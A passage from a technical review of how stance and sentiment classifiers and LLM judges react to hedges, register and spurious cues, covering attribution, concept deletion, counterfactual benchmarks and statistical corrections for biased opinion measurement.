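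| "Honestly" | 0.8 | −0.231 | −0.307 | −0.178 | 0.156 | 0.533 |
| All other words | 0.8 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.009 | −0.003 | −0.012 |

The SHAP values are presumably in units of raw score, before softmax, because 1.579 is too large to be a change in probability. If so, "honestly" at full strength raised the score for five stars by 2.43 relative to the score for one star, which multiplies the odds by about 11. At λ = 0.8 it multiplied them by about 2. The value for five stars and the accuracy lost when the researchers reversed the cue both fell by two thirds between the two settings, which supports the SHAP results. The robust training method AFR, which had hardly improved accuracy on the reversed test, also left the value for "honestly" almost unchanged, at 1.514.

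The near-zero average values for other words don't show that BERT ignored what the reviews said. "Delicious" and "disgusting" push the score in opposite directions, and most words in a review are neutral, so the average would be close to zero even if BERT relied heavily on opinion words. An average of absolute values would have been more informative.

SHAP values for the 15 synonyms of "honestly" were smaller (0.332 for five stars), and those for country names were smaller still (0.193). Zhou and colleagues did not report values for the register cue. Such values would be hard to interpret, because any single word contributes little to a passage's formality.

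Redundant words cause a related difficulty. Raphalen and colleagues, who used SHAP on their decision trees, warn that it treats features as independent and therefore understates those that overlap, such as two different counts of pronouns. If either of the two hedges in "It seems the tax may work" would have the full effect alone, SHAP gives each only half the credit. Their analysis did expose one coincidence, in which the words "nine" and "four" counted as evidence of an apology, probably because the data contained only 128 apologies, some of which corrected a number.

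Even an accurate attribution doesn't show that a classifier is at fault. A high attribution value for the word "may" is correct in a model that scores certainty, and in a stance classifier it might only reflect how the annotators labeled the texts.

### Deleting a property from the vectors

Attribution describes how a model responds to its input words. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, instead delete a property from the model's vectors and check whether its performance suffers. Applied to hedging in a stance classifier, the procedure would begin with a linear probe that separates hedged texts from flat ones. The probe's weights define a direction *w* in the space of vectors. With *w* scaled to length 1, the next step subtracts from each vector *h* the part that lies along that direction:

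*h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h*) *w*

If *h* is (2, 1) and *w* is (0.6, 0.8), then *w* · *h* is 2 and *h*′ is (0.8, −0.6). Since *w* · *h*′ is 0, this probe can no longer detect hedging. A new probe might still detect it along another direction, so the researcher repeats the two steps until no linear probe can do so better than chance. This method is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The researcher then runs the rest of the classifier on the cleaned vectors. If its labels change, it may have been using the hedge.

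Two controls are necessary. Deleting anything from a vector can hurt performance, so the researcher also deletes the same number of random directions and checks that this hurts performance less. The researcher then gives the deleted property back to the model as an explicit label and retrains the last layer. If performance doesn't recover, the procedure removed something else as well.

Elazar and colleagues tested six properties, none of them hedging, on BERT's original task of predicting words. A probe was 85% accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet deleting this information raised word prediction accuracy slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2%. For information about names (people, places and so on), the probe was 93.5% accurate, and deleting the information lowered word prediction accuracy to 83.1%. Across the six properties,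 probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion. Six is a small sample, but the phrase result alone shows that a model can represent something at a given layer without using it from there on.

INLP has since turned out to be too destructive. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests and compared INLP with two newer methods. Mean projection takes the average vector of each class, subtracts the average of all the other classes, and deletes the resulting direction. LEACE also works from averages, but first rescales the vectors so that it can remove all linearly readable information with as little change as possible. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words after targeted deletion, followed by its accuracy after random deletion. Accuracy was 94.1%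 before any deletion.

| Method | Grammatical relations | Detailed word classes | Broad word classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, random deletion did more harm than targeted deletion in two of the three tests, so those tests give no evidence that BERT uses the property. The reason is probably the number of deletions, since INLP removed 779 directions for grammatical relations, more than the 768 entries in BERT's vectors. Mean projection removed 41. With the newer methods, random deletion had almost no effect and targeted deletion clearly hurt, as one would expect if BERT uses the information. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues point out that many researchers still use INLP, so it is worth checking which method a study used.

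### What else deletion removes

Hedging has only two classes, hedged and flat, so mean projection would delete a single direction. General damage would be slight, but the direction might contain more than hedging. Suppose 70% of the hedged posts about a tax oppose it, compared with 30% of the flat ones. If caution and opposition each add a fixed amount to a post's vector, the difference between the two averages is

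average(hedged) − average(flat) = caution + (0.7 − 0.3) × opposition

Deleting this direction would remove some of the information about which side a writer takes, so the classifier's accuracy would fall and it would seem to have relied on hedges. The second term is zero if opponents make up the same share of the hedged posts as of the flat posts.

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, found this kind of overlap in BERT's whole-text vectors for short biographies labelled by gender and by 28 professions. Deleting profession with LEACE also made gender harder to recover from the vectors. Deleting gender did not make profession noticeably harder to recover, so testing one direction doesn't show what happens in the other.

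They also found that BERT stores information redundantly. A standard probe could read a person's gender from certain directions in the vector, but gender was still readable from the rest of the vector after those directions were removed. So if a researcher deletes the direction a probe uses to detect hedges and the stance labels stay the same, the classifier may have ignored hedges, or it may have picked them up from elsewhere in the vector. Training a new probe on the edited vectors helps to distinguish these cases.

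LEACE did much better on this point, but its guarantee covers only the texts used to calculate the deletion. On new texts, Naowarat and colleagues could still recover some of the deleted information from a fine-tuned BERT. Their result matters here because every stance classifier is a fine-tuned model.

These methods remove only information that a linear probe can detect, and a more flexible classifier might recover the rest. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tries to remove nonlinear information too. It trains new classifiers on the cleaned vectors, one to detect the deleted property and one to perform the main task, and adjusts how much main-task performance to give up for more complete removal. Its experiments use frozen vectors from BERT and other pretrained models, so they don't show how well the method would work inside a fine-tuned stance classifier. Nobody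 seems to have published a deletion test for hedging in such a classifier.

Deleting a direction is also a poor test of whether a classifier uses the claim. In a classifier that decides whether a post supports a tax, the direction that separates "the tax works" from "the tax fails" is close to the direction that determines the label. Deleting it would ruin the classifier whether it relied on the claim or just counted negative words.

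### CEBaB

Edited texts can test more directly whether a classifier uses content, and they can also show whether an explanation method gives the right answer. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers edit 2,299 restaurant reviews to change what each one said about the food, service, ambiance or noise. In one simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". With the edits, the collection has 15,089 texts, and five people rated each one from one to five stars.

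The researchers fine-tuned BERT to predict star ratings. The table shows the average change when an edit turned a negative comment into a positive one.

| Edited aspect | Change in human rating | Change in BERT's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT responded to what the reviews said and, like people, gave food the most weight. Abraham and colleagues describe BERT's figures and the human ones as well aligned, but BERT's reaction to service was nearly 50% larger than the human one. As with the edited film reviews, BERT could have produced much of this pattern by weighing opinion words, if it gave more weight to words about food.

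These measured changes then served as the answer key for explanation methods. Each method had to predict how BERT's output would change if one aspect of a review changed. Its error is the average distance between the real change and the predicted one:

error = average of Dist( *f*(edited) − *f*(original), predicted change )

*f* gives BERT's probabilities for the five ratings. One version of Dist compares only the direction of the two changes, another only their size, and a third both. The table gives results for three methods and for random predictions, and lower scores are better.

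| Method | Direction | Size | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prediction | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Average difference between reviews with each value of the aspect | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Regression on all four aspects | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Output for another review with the desired aspects | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

The last method, a simple baseline, finds a different real review with the same combination of good and bad aspects as the edited one would have, and uses BERT's output for that review. It beat most of the more elaborate methods, including one based on SHAP. TCAV, which multiplies the classifier's gradient by a probe's direction, was no better than random at predicting the direction of a change. INLP tied for first at predicting the direction of a change but not its size, and it can estimate the effect of removing a comment but not of reversing it.

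This is a reason for caution about inferring a hedge's influence directly from a gradient or a probe. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the baseline and the regression, unlike TCAV and INLP, had information about all four aspects and about the change in question. Still, a researcher who wants to know how a classifier responds to "may" can get a more dependable answer by adding the word to real texts. Explanation methods are useful for finding words worth testing.

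*LIBERTy* (2026) continues this approach with newer language models. It also defines a concept's effect as the change in a model's output when only that concept changes, but it takes its texts from simulated scenarios in which the causes are known. CEBaB's edits concern food and service, and none isolates hedging. A set of many different claims, each written in the same four versions as the tax sentence, would provide an answer key for hedges.

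## Errors in stance and sentiment measurements

Researchers who measure opinion usually average the labels of thousands of texts to estimate a group's support for a policy, or compare the averages of two groups. Errors that affect both groups equally do limited damage to a comparison, but errors that depend on phrasing can do much more because some groups hedge more than others.

### Two groups with the same opinion

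Suppose 60% of the posts from each of two groups favour a tax. Group A hedges 20% of its favourable posts and group B hedges 70%. A stance classifier detects 90% of the plain favourable posts but 60% of the hedged ones, and it never labels any other post "favour". In group A it detects 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84% of the favourable posts, so it measures support at 0.84 × 60% = 50.4%.

| | Group A | Group B |
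|---|---|---|
| True support | 60% | 60% |
| Favourable posts with a hedge | 20% | 70% |
| Favourable posts detected | 84% | 69% |
| Measured support | 50.4% | 41.4% |
| Posts classified correctly | 90.4% | 81.4% |

The classifier has created a 9-point gap between groups that agree, and only group A seems to have a majority in favour. The gap is the product of three numbers:

gap = support × difference in detection × difference in hedging = 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.09

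If two groups hedge equally often, the gap is zero, so the same classifier can be safe for one comparison and misleading for another. It can also hide a real difference. If 73% of group B's posts favoured the tax, the classifier would measure about 50.4% for both groups. Hedging can also distort a trend over time. If a critical report made a group hedge 70% of its favourable posts instead of 20%, the group's measured support would fall by 9 points even if nobody changed sides.

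High overall accuracy doesn't rule this out. If the groups are equally large, the classifier labels 85.9% of all posts correctly. Another classifier could reach the same accuracy by missing 23.5% of both hedged and unhedged favourable posts. It would measure 45.9% support in both groups, which is too low but correctly shows no difference between them. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulated regression on labels that were 90% accurate. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

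Collecting more posts only makes the false gap look more certain. With 100 posts per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 14 points either side of the gap and usually includes zero, but with 10,000 per group it extends only 1.4 points. More training examples may not help either if they link hedging to the labels the same way the old ones do.

The error also depends on which label the missed posts receive. Suppose they are labeled "neither", and the classifier misses hedged opposition as often as hedged support. It then labels 50.4% of posts "for" and 33.6% "against" in group A, and 41.4% "for" and 27.6% "against" in group B. Support is 60% of the posts labeled "for" or "against" in both groups, so leaving out the "neither" posts removes the gap. This doesn't work if the classifier labels hedged support as "against".

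Averaging probabilities can create a gap between groups even when every label is correct. The invented "softener" gave a favourable claim a probability of 0.95 when it was stated flatly and 0.60 when it was hedged. For an unfavourable claim, the probabilities were 0.05 and 0.40. If opponents hedge as often as supporters, the average probability is 57.6% for group A and 54.1% for group B.

### Sentiment as a measure of stance

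*Sentiment Is Not Stance* (Bestvater and Monroe, 2022) shows how much such errors can change a finding. It covers a more extreme case than hedging, in which researchers measure stance using sentiment, which is supposed to follow tone. One of its datasets consists of hand-labelled tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 nomination to the US Supreme Court, during which Christine Blasey Ford accused him of sexual assault.

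| | Positive tweets | Negative tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of confirming Kavanaugh | 521 | 1,467 |
| Oppose confirming Kavanaugh | 391 | 1,281 |

Both sides were angry, supporters about the accusations and delays and opponents about Kavanaugh. By these counts, 54% of the tweets approve of his confirmation but only 25% are positive. Using sentiment to measure support would have understated it by more than half, even if every sentiment label were correct.

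Another dataset contains 7,146 survey answers that mention Donald Trump, written in response to questions about what made people proud, hopeful, angry or worried. About 40% of the answers came from people who approved of Trump, and about 43% were positive, so average sentiment was close to average stance. But the two disagreed in 24% of the answers, for example when someone was proud of the Democrats for standing up to Trump. These disagreements mostly cancelled out in the overall average, but not when Bestvater and Monroe compared liberals with conservatives.

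That comparison used logistic regression to predict approval from each author's ideology. The slope is the change in the log odds of approval for each step in the conservative direction. VADER, in the first row, is a sentiment word list. The other classifiers are fine-tuned BERT models.

| Texts | Sentiment classifier | Stance classifier | People's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about the 2017 Women's March | −0.35 (VADER) | −0.76 | −1.87 |
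| Survey answers about Trump | 0.41 | 0.99 | 2.20 |
| Tweets about Kavanaugh | −0.005 | 1.37 | 2.16 |

For Kavanaugh, a slope of 2.16 means that each step multiplies the odds of approval by 8.7, while a slope of −0.005 leaves them practically unchanged. A researcher who relied on sentiment would have concluded that ideology was unrelated to support for a conservative judge. The sentiment classifier measured sentiment well, with an F1 of 0.954, but its F1 on stance was 0.582.

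The stance classifier's result better illustrates how high accuracy can mislead. Its F1 on the Kavanaugh tweets was 0.938, yet its slope was more than a third smaller than the one from human labels. Reliance on phrasing may not be the cause, because random errors also flatten the slope. If a classifier flips 6% of labels at random, a group that approves unanimously will appear to have 6% opponents. The comparison on the Trump answers is also somewhat unfair, because the last column uses approval that people reported elsewhere in the survey, which their answers didn't always reveal.

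Measuring stance instead of sentiment did not change every conclusion. An earlier study of the Women's March had inferred broad support from the positive tone of tweets. Using a stance classifier, Bestvater and Monroe found even more support in tweets about the largest local marches, and tweets with negative language were more likely to express approval of the march than opposition to it.

### Two sides of a conflict on Telegram

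*A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (Zafeiropoulos, Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) contains a real example of the two-group problem. The study analysed 87,617 messages, collected in roughly equal numbers from eight pro-Israel and eight pro-Palestine channels. It compared a DeBERTa model trained for natural language inference, but not on this conflict, with BERTweet fine-tuned on 736 hand-labelled messages.

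| | Pro-Palestine | Pro-Israel |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, hand-labelled messages detected | 43.9% | 70.4% |
| DeBERTa, share of all messages | 14.5% | 27.4% |
| BERTweet, hand-labelled messages detected | 75.1% | 73.1% |
| BERTweet, share of all messages | 27.9% | 30.6% |

DeBERTa classified almost twice as many messages as pro-Israel as it did pro-Palestine, and its error rates are enough to produce that ratio. In the hand-labelled sample, which has 253 messages from each side, it gave roughly 240 pro-Israel labels and 120 pro-Palestine ones. It rarely confused the two sides, but it labelled nearly half of the pro-Palestine messages neutral.

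Phrasing only partly explains the missed messages. Many were formal military and political statements from Iran, Hezbollah and the Houthis, which read like news reports. But one of these, which reported that Iranian air defences had shot down a hostile drone, also made no claim about Palestine. The annotator labelled it pro-Palestine because of the channel's wider outlook. The same annotator labelled all 736 messages, so the detection rates depend on one person's judgement of such cases.

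Fine-tuning mostly removed the imbalance, but BERTweet has a smaller bias of its own. Of the 736 hand-labelled messages, it labelled 269 pro-Palestine and 224 pro-Israel, while the annotator had assigned 253 to each side. If it made similar errors on the full collection, the actual pro-Israel share would be somewhat larger than its near-even split indicates.

The study also found more negative sentiment in pro-Palestine messages, but it grouped messages by the classifiers' stance labels, which can make the comparison partly circular. If a classifier detects a side only by its strongest language, it will assign emotional messages to that side and label calm ones "neutral". The gap is unlikely to be purely an artefact, because it appeared with all three of the study's methods, including a keyword list. Grouping the messages by channel instead would avoid the problem.

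### Hedged language from central banks

Researchers often use central bankers' sentences to build an index of whether policy is about to tighten ("hawkish") or loosen ("dovish"). In *LabelFusion-TS*, Schlee, Lukassen and Weisser (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on Federal Reserve sentences published up to September 2015 and tested it on 418 later ones. Its F1, weighted by label frequency, was 66.1. Central bankers hedge deliberately, and the researchers argue that this often leaves the direction open, so that "the Committee will act as appropriate" can mean a rate rise or a cut depending on the economy.

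If they are right, time periods behave like the two groups. A classifier that learned to read a stock phrase as hawkish while rates were rising would misread it in every statement of a later easing cycle, and averaging the statements would not cancel the error.

But their evidence for this is thin. The dovish sentence they cite from 2019 also mentions "muted inflation pressures", which by itself points towards easing. The neutral one from 2000 says that the Fed should "update" its published ranges for money growth "as appropriate", so both the phrase and the subject are different. They also needed an exact date for each sentence, so they left out sentences that recur in documents from several dates. That excludes the stock phrases for which the problem would be worst.

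Their remedy combines RoBERTa with a language model's label and six series of economic data, including interest rates and inflation. The combined system scored 67.4 on average, and 70.2 when they pooled 27 versions of it. The 67.4 is the fairer comparison with RoBERTa's 66.1, because the 66.1 is also an average, taken over separate training runs. They report no version that leaves out only the economic data, so it is unclear how much of the small gain came from that data.

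### Studies of phrasing itself

A researcher may also want to study the phrasing itself. *DeSMOG* (Luo, Card and Jurafsky, 2020) examines how US news outlets frame opinions about global warming. In "Mistaken scientists claim that global warming is serious", the words "mistaken" and "claim" cast doubt on the opinion. A classifier that received the whole sentence might use "claim" to decide that the sentence dismisses global warming. The researchers would then find a link between the verb and the stance, but their own classifier would have helped to create that link.

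They avoided this by giving both BERT and the annotators only the embedded opinion, here "global warming is serious", without the source or the verb. BERT's labels matched the annotators' combined judgement for 75% of the test opinions, compared with 71% for the more reliable individual annotators.

Luo and colleagues then classified 500,000 opinions from 56,000 articles. Outlets on both sides tended to use verbs such as "understand" for opinions they shared and "claim" for those they rejected, and right-leaning outlets cast doubt on the other side more often. BERT never saw the verbs, so it cannot have produced this pattern by reading them. The verbs could still be indirectly linked to BERT's accuracy if outlets that doubt an opinion also paraphrase it in exaggerated terms that are easier to classify. Comparing BERT's accuracy on opinions introduced by "claim" with its accuracy on those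 introduced by "understand" would reveal such a link.

They also found that outlets often attribute an opinion to someone known for holding the opposite one, as in "Exxon knows that fossil fuels caused global warming". This happened in 37% of the relevant cases in left-leaning outlets and 38% in right-leaning ones. Classifier errors inflate these figures. BERT confused the two sides in just under 9% of all test opinions, or about 16% of those that took a side. If it made these errors equally often for every source, the true figure would be about 31%, ignoring neutral opinions that it mislabelled.

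Researchers cannot remove the framing words when the categories combine style with content. Suppose a researcher sorts forum posts about AI into "abstract risk" (philosophical discussion of future systems) and "tangible risk" (empirical discussion of current ones). An encoder turns each post into a vector, and the researcher assigns the post to the category whose example sentences have the most similar vectors. If the share of "tangible" posts rises, writers may be discussing different risks, or the same risks in a more empirical style. Labeling the risk and the style separately would distinguish these possibilities.

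### Hand-labelled samples for each kind of phrasing

To find out whether a classifier treats hedged texts differently, a researcher needs enough hand-labelled examples of them. A random sample of 200 posts from group A would contain only about 24 hedged favourable posts. If the classifier detected 60% of them, the margin of error on that figure would be about 20 percentage points.

A stratified sample solves this by drawing a set number of posts from each stratum, such as group A's hedged posts or group B's plain ones. A hedge word list misses many hedges, but it is good enough for sorting the posts as long as annotators then mark the hedges they find. If the groups differ in register, formal and casual posts also need separate strata. With 100 favourable posts in each stratum, the margin of error is about 10 points at a detection rate of 60% and 6 points at 90%.

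The researcher should then report, for each stratum, the share of favourable posts that the classifier detects and the share of other posts that it wrongly labels "favour". Any overall figure has to weight the strata by their size in the collection, since hedged posts make up a larger share of the sample than of the collection.

Burnham gives an example of such reporting, separating texts that name their target from texts that don't. Among texts about Trump, human coders disagreed on 19.5% of those that contained his name and 34.0% of those that did not. An NLI classifier lost the most accuracy when the name was missing and classifiers trained on the task lost less, which a single accuracy figure would not have shown.

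Separate labels for direction and certainty also help, because annotators no longer have to use "neither" to record doubt. "It seems the tax may work" can then be labelled both "favour" and "uncertain". *Words That Unite The World* (2025) labels 25,000 sentences from central banks for the direction of policy and, separately, as certain or uncertain. RoBERTa-large was the best model on both tasks, scoring 0.740 on direction and 0.846 on certainty. The direction task has four labels and the certainty task only two, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Researchers can use the two sets of labels to check whether errors about direction are more common in uncertain sentences.

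### Correcting the estimates

Measuring the errors also makes it possible to correct for them. Egami and colleagues developed a method called design-based supervised learning, in which people label a random sample of the texts and every text receives a corrected value:

corrected value = *g* + (*R* / *π*) × (*Y* − *g*)

Here *Y* is the human label, 1 for "favour" and 0 otherwise. *R* is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not, and *π* is the probability that the researcher selects the text for labelling. *g* is a prediction of the human label. In the simplest case, *g* is the classifier's label. In the full method, a second model predicts the human label from the classifier's label and other facts about the text, and it never trains on the text whose label it predicts.

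Suppose each of the two groups wrote 10,000 posts and people label a random 500 from each, so *π* is 0.05. In group B the classifier finds 4,140 favourable posts. The sample should contain about 93 favourable posts that the classifier missed, and each of them adds 1/0.05, or 20, to the total. The corrected count is 4,140 + 93 × 20 = 6,000, or 60%. In group A it is 5,040 + 48 × 20, also 6,000, so the false gap disappears, apart from sampling error.

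The hand-labelled posts alone would also give an unbiased estimate, but a less precise one. In this example, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 6 points with the hand labels alone and about 4 points with the classifier's labels added. Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets and found low bias and reliable confidence intervals.

The method works even if the classifier is biased, although a better classifier gives more precise results. The researcher must know *π*, the probability that a text is selected for hand labelling, for every text, and *π* must never be zero. Checking only the texts that the classifier labelled with high confidence violates this requirement and may leave out the hedged texts. Researchers can sample extra hedged texts as long as *π* records their higher probability of selection. The sample must also come from the collection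 under study, so hand labels from last year's posts cannot correct measurements of this year's posts.

Prediction-powered inference follows the same principle. Its basic form takes the classifier's average over all the texts and adds the average difference between human and classifier labels in a random sample. For the two groups, this is the same calculation. This form assumes that the hand-labelled texts are a random draw from the same population as the rest.

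Neither method fixes individual labels. A corrected value can be 20 or −19, which is meaningful only in an average or a regression. Replacing the encoder with a more accurate model could shrink the corrections, but the researcher would still need the sample to measure by how much.

### When the human labels are wrong

These corrections pull the estimates towards the human labels, including any mistakes in them. If annotators label a fifth of the hedged favourable posts "neither", the corrected estimates become 57.6% for group A and 51.6% for group B, restoring 6 percentage points of the false gap. Annotators' own views also affect the labels, though usually less. Luo and colleagues found that Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as other annotators to judge that an opinion treats global warming as a serious concern.

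*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds a second correction, for errors in the annotators' labels. Ordinary annotators label a random sample of texts, and an expert decides the correct label for a random subset of it. The expert's decisions are used to correct the annotators' labels, which are then used to correct the classifier's. In simulations and a test on Wikipedia comments, this method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone, as long as the annotators' labels were informative.

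Many projects call in an expert only when two annotators disagree, which can miss errors that both annotators make. For example, both may have labeled the same cautious endorsement "neither". Chew and Williams allow the expert to concentrate on disagreements, as long as every text in the sample has some chance of review.

The method takes the expert's label as correct by definition. Chew and Williams describe the target as the label the expert procedure would assign, which may differ from any objective truth. If the expert's instructions count "It seems the tax may work" as "neither", the correction will reproduce that choice in both groups, and group B will still appear less supportive because it hedges more.

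## Large language models given the same judging task

A prompted language model judges a text from written instructions, without training on the study's labels. Unlike a fine-tuned encoder, it can't learn from those labels that hedged posts are usually labelled "against", but it may have learned similar links from its much larger training data. A language model fine-tuned on the labels can learn such links from them too, and the fine-tuned Llama models did follow planted cues.

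### Accuracy and cost

A fine-tuned encoder can be more accurate than a prompted model. In *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Social Media*, He, Tang and Chen (2026) tested RoBERTa and a prompted language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on three stance datasets: SemEval-2016, VAST (texts from *New York Times* debates) and C-STANCE (Chinese social media posts). RoBERTa, fine-tuned on each dataset in turn, got 65%, 74% and 78% of the stances right, while Gemini got 58%, 57% and 52%. Gemini was told to answer "neutral" when in doubt, which may have made it mislabel some texts that only imply a stance. It is also a small model from 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

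Some earlier comparisons on stance found that prompted language models did better than a BERT-based model, while others found the reverse, according to the review *Rethinking stance detection* (2025). *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) compared systems on ten emotion datasets. The three best systems without task-specific training scored on average about one point below encoders fine-tuned on the same dataset, though the true gap could be 4 or 5 points. They clearly beat encoders fine-tuned on a different dataset, perhaps partly because those encoders still rely on cues learned from that dataset.

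Encoders are faster as well as cheaper than large language models. Valdes Gonzalez found that they typically answered 3 to 10 times faster on binary sentiment tasks. However, they need labelled examples. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuned models needed about 100 on average to match prompted models, but sometimes thousands on two-label tasks.

One compromise is to send the language model only the texts the encoder is unsure about. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* describes an experiment in which this came within about 2% of the language model's accuracy in half the time. But if hedges make the encoder unsure, the language model will label most of the hedged texts and the encoder most of the plain ones. In opinion research, a gap between two groups could then reflect a difference between the two models if one group hedges more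 than the other.

### Rewording posts until the label changes

He and colleagues also tested how easily rewording changes a label. An automated search repeatedly reworded posts that a model had labelled correctly, with instructions to keep the meaning and stance, until the label changed or the attempts ran out. The last column of the table is the model's accuracy multiplied by the share of correct labels that did not change.

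| Dataset | Model | Correct at first | Correct labels that changed | Correct and unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016 | BERT | 62% | 56% | 27% |
| | RoBERTa | 65% | 67% | 21% |
| | Gemini | 58% | 77% | 13% |
| VAST | BERT | 70% | 88% | 8% |
| | RoBERTa | 74% | 71% | 22% |
| | Gemini | 57% | 66% | 20% |
| C-STANCE | BERT | 76% | 91% | 7% |
| | RoBERTa | 78% | 88% | 9% |
| | Gemini | 52% | 74% | 14% |

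The prompted Gemini changed fewer labels than the encoders on VAST and C-STANCE, but it changed the most on SemEval-2016. He and colleagues describe it as the most robust of their models, but it has no consistent advantage over RoBERTa once its lower accuracy is taken into account.

These are worst-case figures, because the search needs to find only one rewording that changes the label. An ordinary paraphrase would change far fewer labels. Some rewordings also lost part of the meaning. An NLI model classified the original SemEval tweet as following from its rewording in only 67% of pairs. One rewording of a tweet against abortion mentions only "the loss of young lives", so "neutral" is a fair label for it. On VAST, the original followed from the rewording in 92% of pairs, so the label changes there are harder to attribute to lost meaning.

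In one VAST example, a writer doubts that 3D printing will replace ordinary manufacturing. The reworded version keeps the doubt and the reasons for it, but BERT's label changed from "against" to "favour". He et al. suggest that encoders attend to phrasing, such as hedges, instead of the claim. This is weak evidence because it is a single example picked out by a search, and the rewording changed much more than the hedges. Gemini made a similar mistake when it labelled a text "neutral" on NATO even though the text still said that "dissolving NATO is long overdue".

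### Simple and complex prose

Language models can also respond to register. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, sorted debate posts and tweets by reading difficulty and by whether they resembled African American or Standard American English. They then prompted five models to label the stances. For each kind of text, they computed

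difference = share of a stance detected in these texts − share detected in all other texts

This is the "difference in detection" from the tax example, where a value of 0.3 helped create a false gap of 9 points between two groups with the same opinion. For reading difficulty, its average size ranged from 0.07 for Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) to 0.20 for Falcon, with GPT-3.5 at 0.08. For dialect, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.09. Some individual values were much larger. Mistral 7B tended to miss opposition to marijuana in simply written posts, and its difference on that topic reached 0.4.

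The averages overstate the problem somewhat because they use absolute values, so chance alone would put them above zero, and the samples were small. Only about 180 of the marijuana posts opposed the drug, and these were split across four levels of difficulty. The simple and complex posts were not paired, so they may have made different arguments. Dubreuil and colleagues did not test any encoders, and the five models they tested are now old.

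### Hedged answers that are still correct

The best evidence on hedges comes from a different task, in which a language model judges whether an answer is correct. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee and colleagues (2024) took 2,000 answers to factual questions that people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o added an expression of certainty ("I am confident") or uncertainty ("I'm not sure") to each answer. Five judges were then given the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer. The table shows the share of GPT-4's correct answers that each judge accepted.

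| Judge | No expression added | Certainty added | Uncertainty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 (70 billion) | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

(The GPT-4-turbo row combines separate results for two sets of questions, because the paper's main table seems to swap that judge's figures for right and wrong answers.)

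Every judge accepted fewer correct answers when the answers were hedged. GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct answers fell by 19 points, so size alone didn't prevent the effect. The judges also rejected more wrong answers when those were hedged. The smaller Llama's accuracy on wrong answers rose from 47% to 87%, so a single accuracy figure for all answers would have obscured part of the effect.

Human judges' accuracy barely changed with the wording. Three groups of three people each judged a different version of the same 100 answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% when the answers expressed neither certainty nor uncertainty, 87.3% when they expressed certainty and 87.0% when they expressed uncertainty. The sample is too small to rule out an effect of a few points, but the judges' accuracy fell far less than GPT-4o's.

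About a fifth of the added phrases that express uncertainty do more than soften an answer. These are "Seems unlikely", "I don't know" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer". A judge could reasonably treat "I don't know, but it was Watson and Crick" as a failure to answer, although the human judges mostly ignored such phrases.

The effect also depends on the task. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct answer from two, a hedge in the correct answer lowered its accuracy only from 93.3% to 88.3%. Lee and colleagues tried warning the judges that such expressions "may be deceiving" and asking them to reason before answering. Both measures reduced the effect, but neither removed it.

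In stance detection, the equivalent error would be labeling a cautious endorsement "neither". All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may do better. No published study appears to have given hedged and unhedged versions of the same claims to both a fine-tuned encoder and a prompted language model.

### Qualifiers in financial news

Newer models may underrate qualified good news. In *SenseAI* (Kabalisa, 2026), GPT-5.2 and two related models labelled 1,439 news items about US companies on a five-point scale from "bearish" (bad for the share price) to "bullish" (good for it). They chose "slightly bullish" for 61.3% of the items and "bullish" for only 2.2%. Kabalisa attributes this to sensitivity to qualifiers and gives the example "strong revenues despite market conditions", which was labelled "slightly bullish". A human reviewer changed 51.4% of the labels, nearly always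 by a small amount and never from bullish to bearish or the reverse.

The labels on bad news don't fit this explanation. The models chose "bearish" (4.8%) more than twice as often as "slightly bearish" (2.2%). If qualifiers generally pulled labels towards the middle, "slightly bearish" should have been more common here too. It is also possible that most of the good news was only slightly good.

Kabalisa did not run the obvious check of deleting "despite market conditions" to see whether the label changes. A single reviewer made all the corrections, and the paper advertises the dataset for sale. The paper shows that this reviewer often disagreed with the models about the strength of a label, but not that qualifiers were the reason.

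### Word counts against language-model labels

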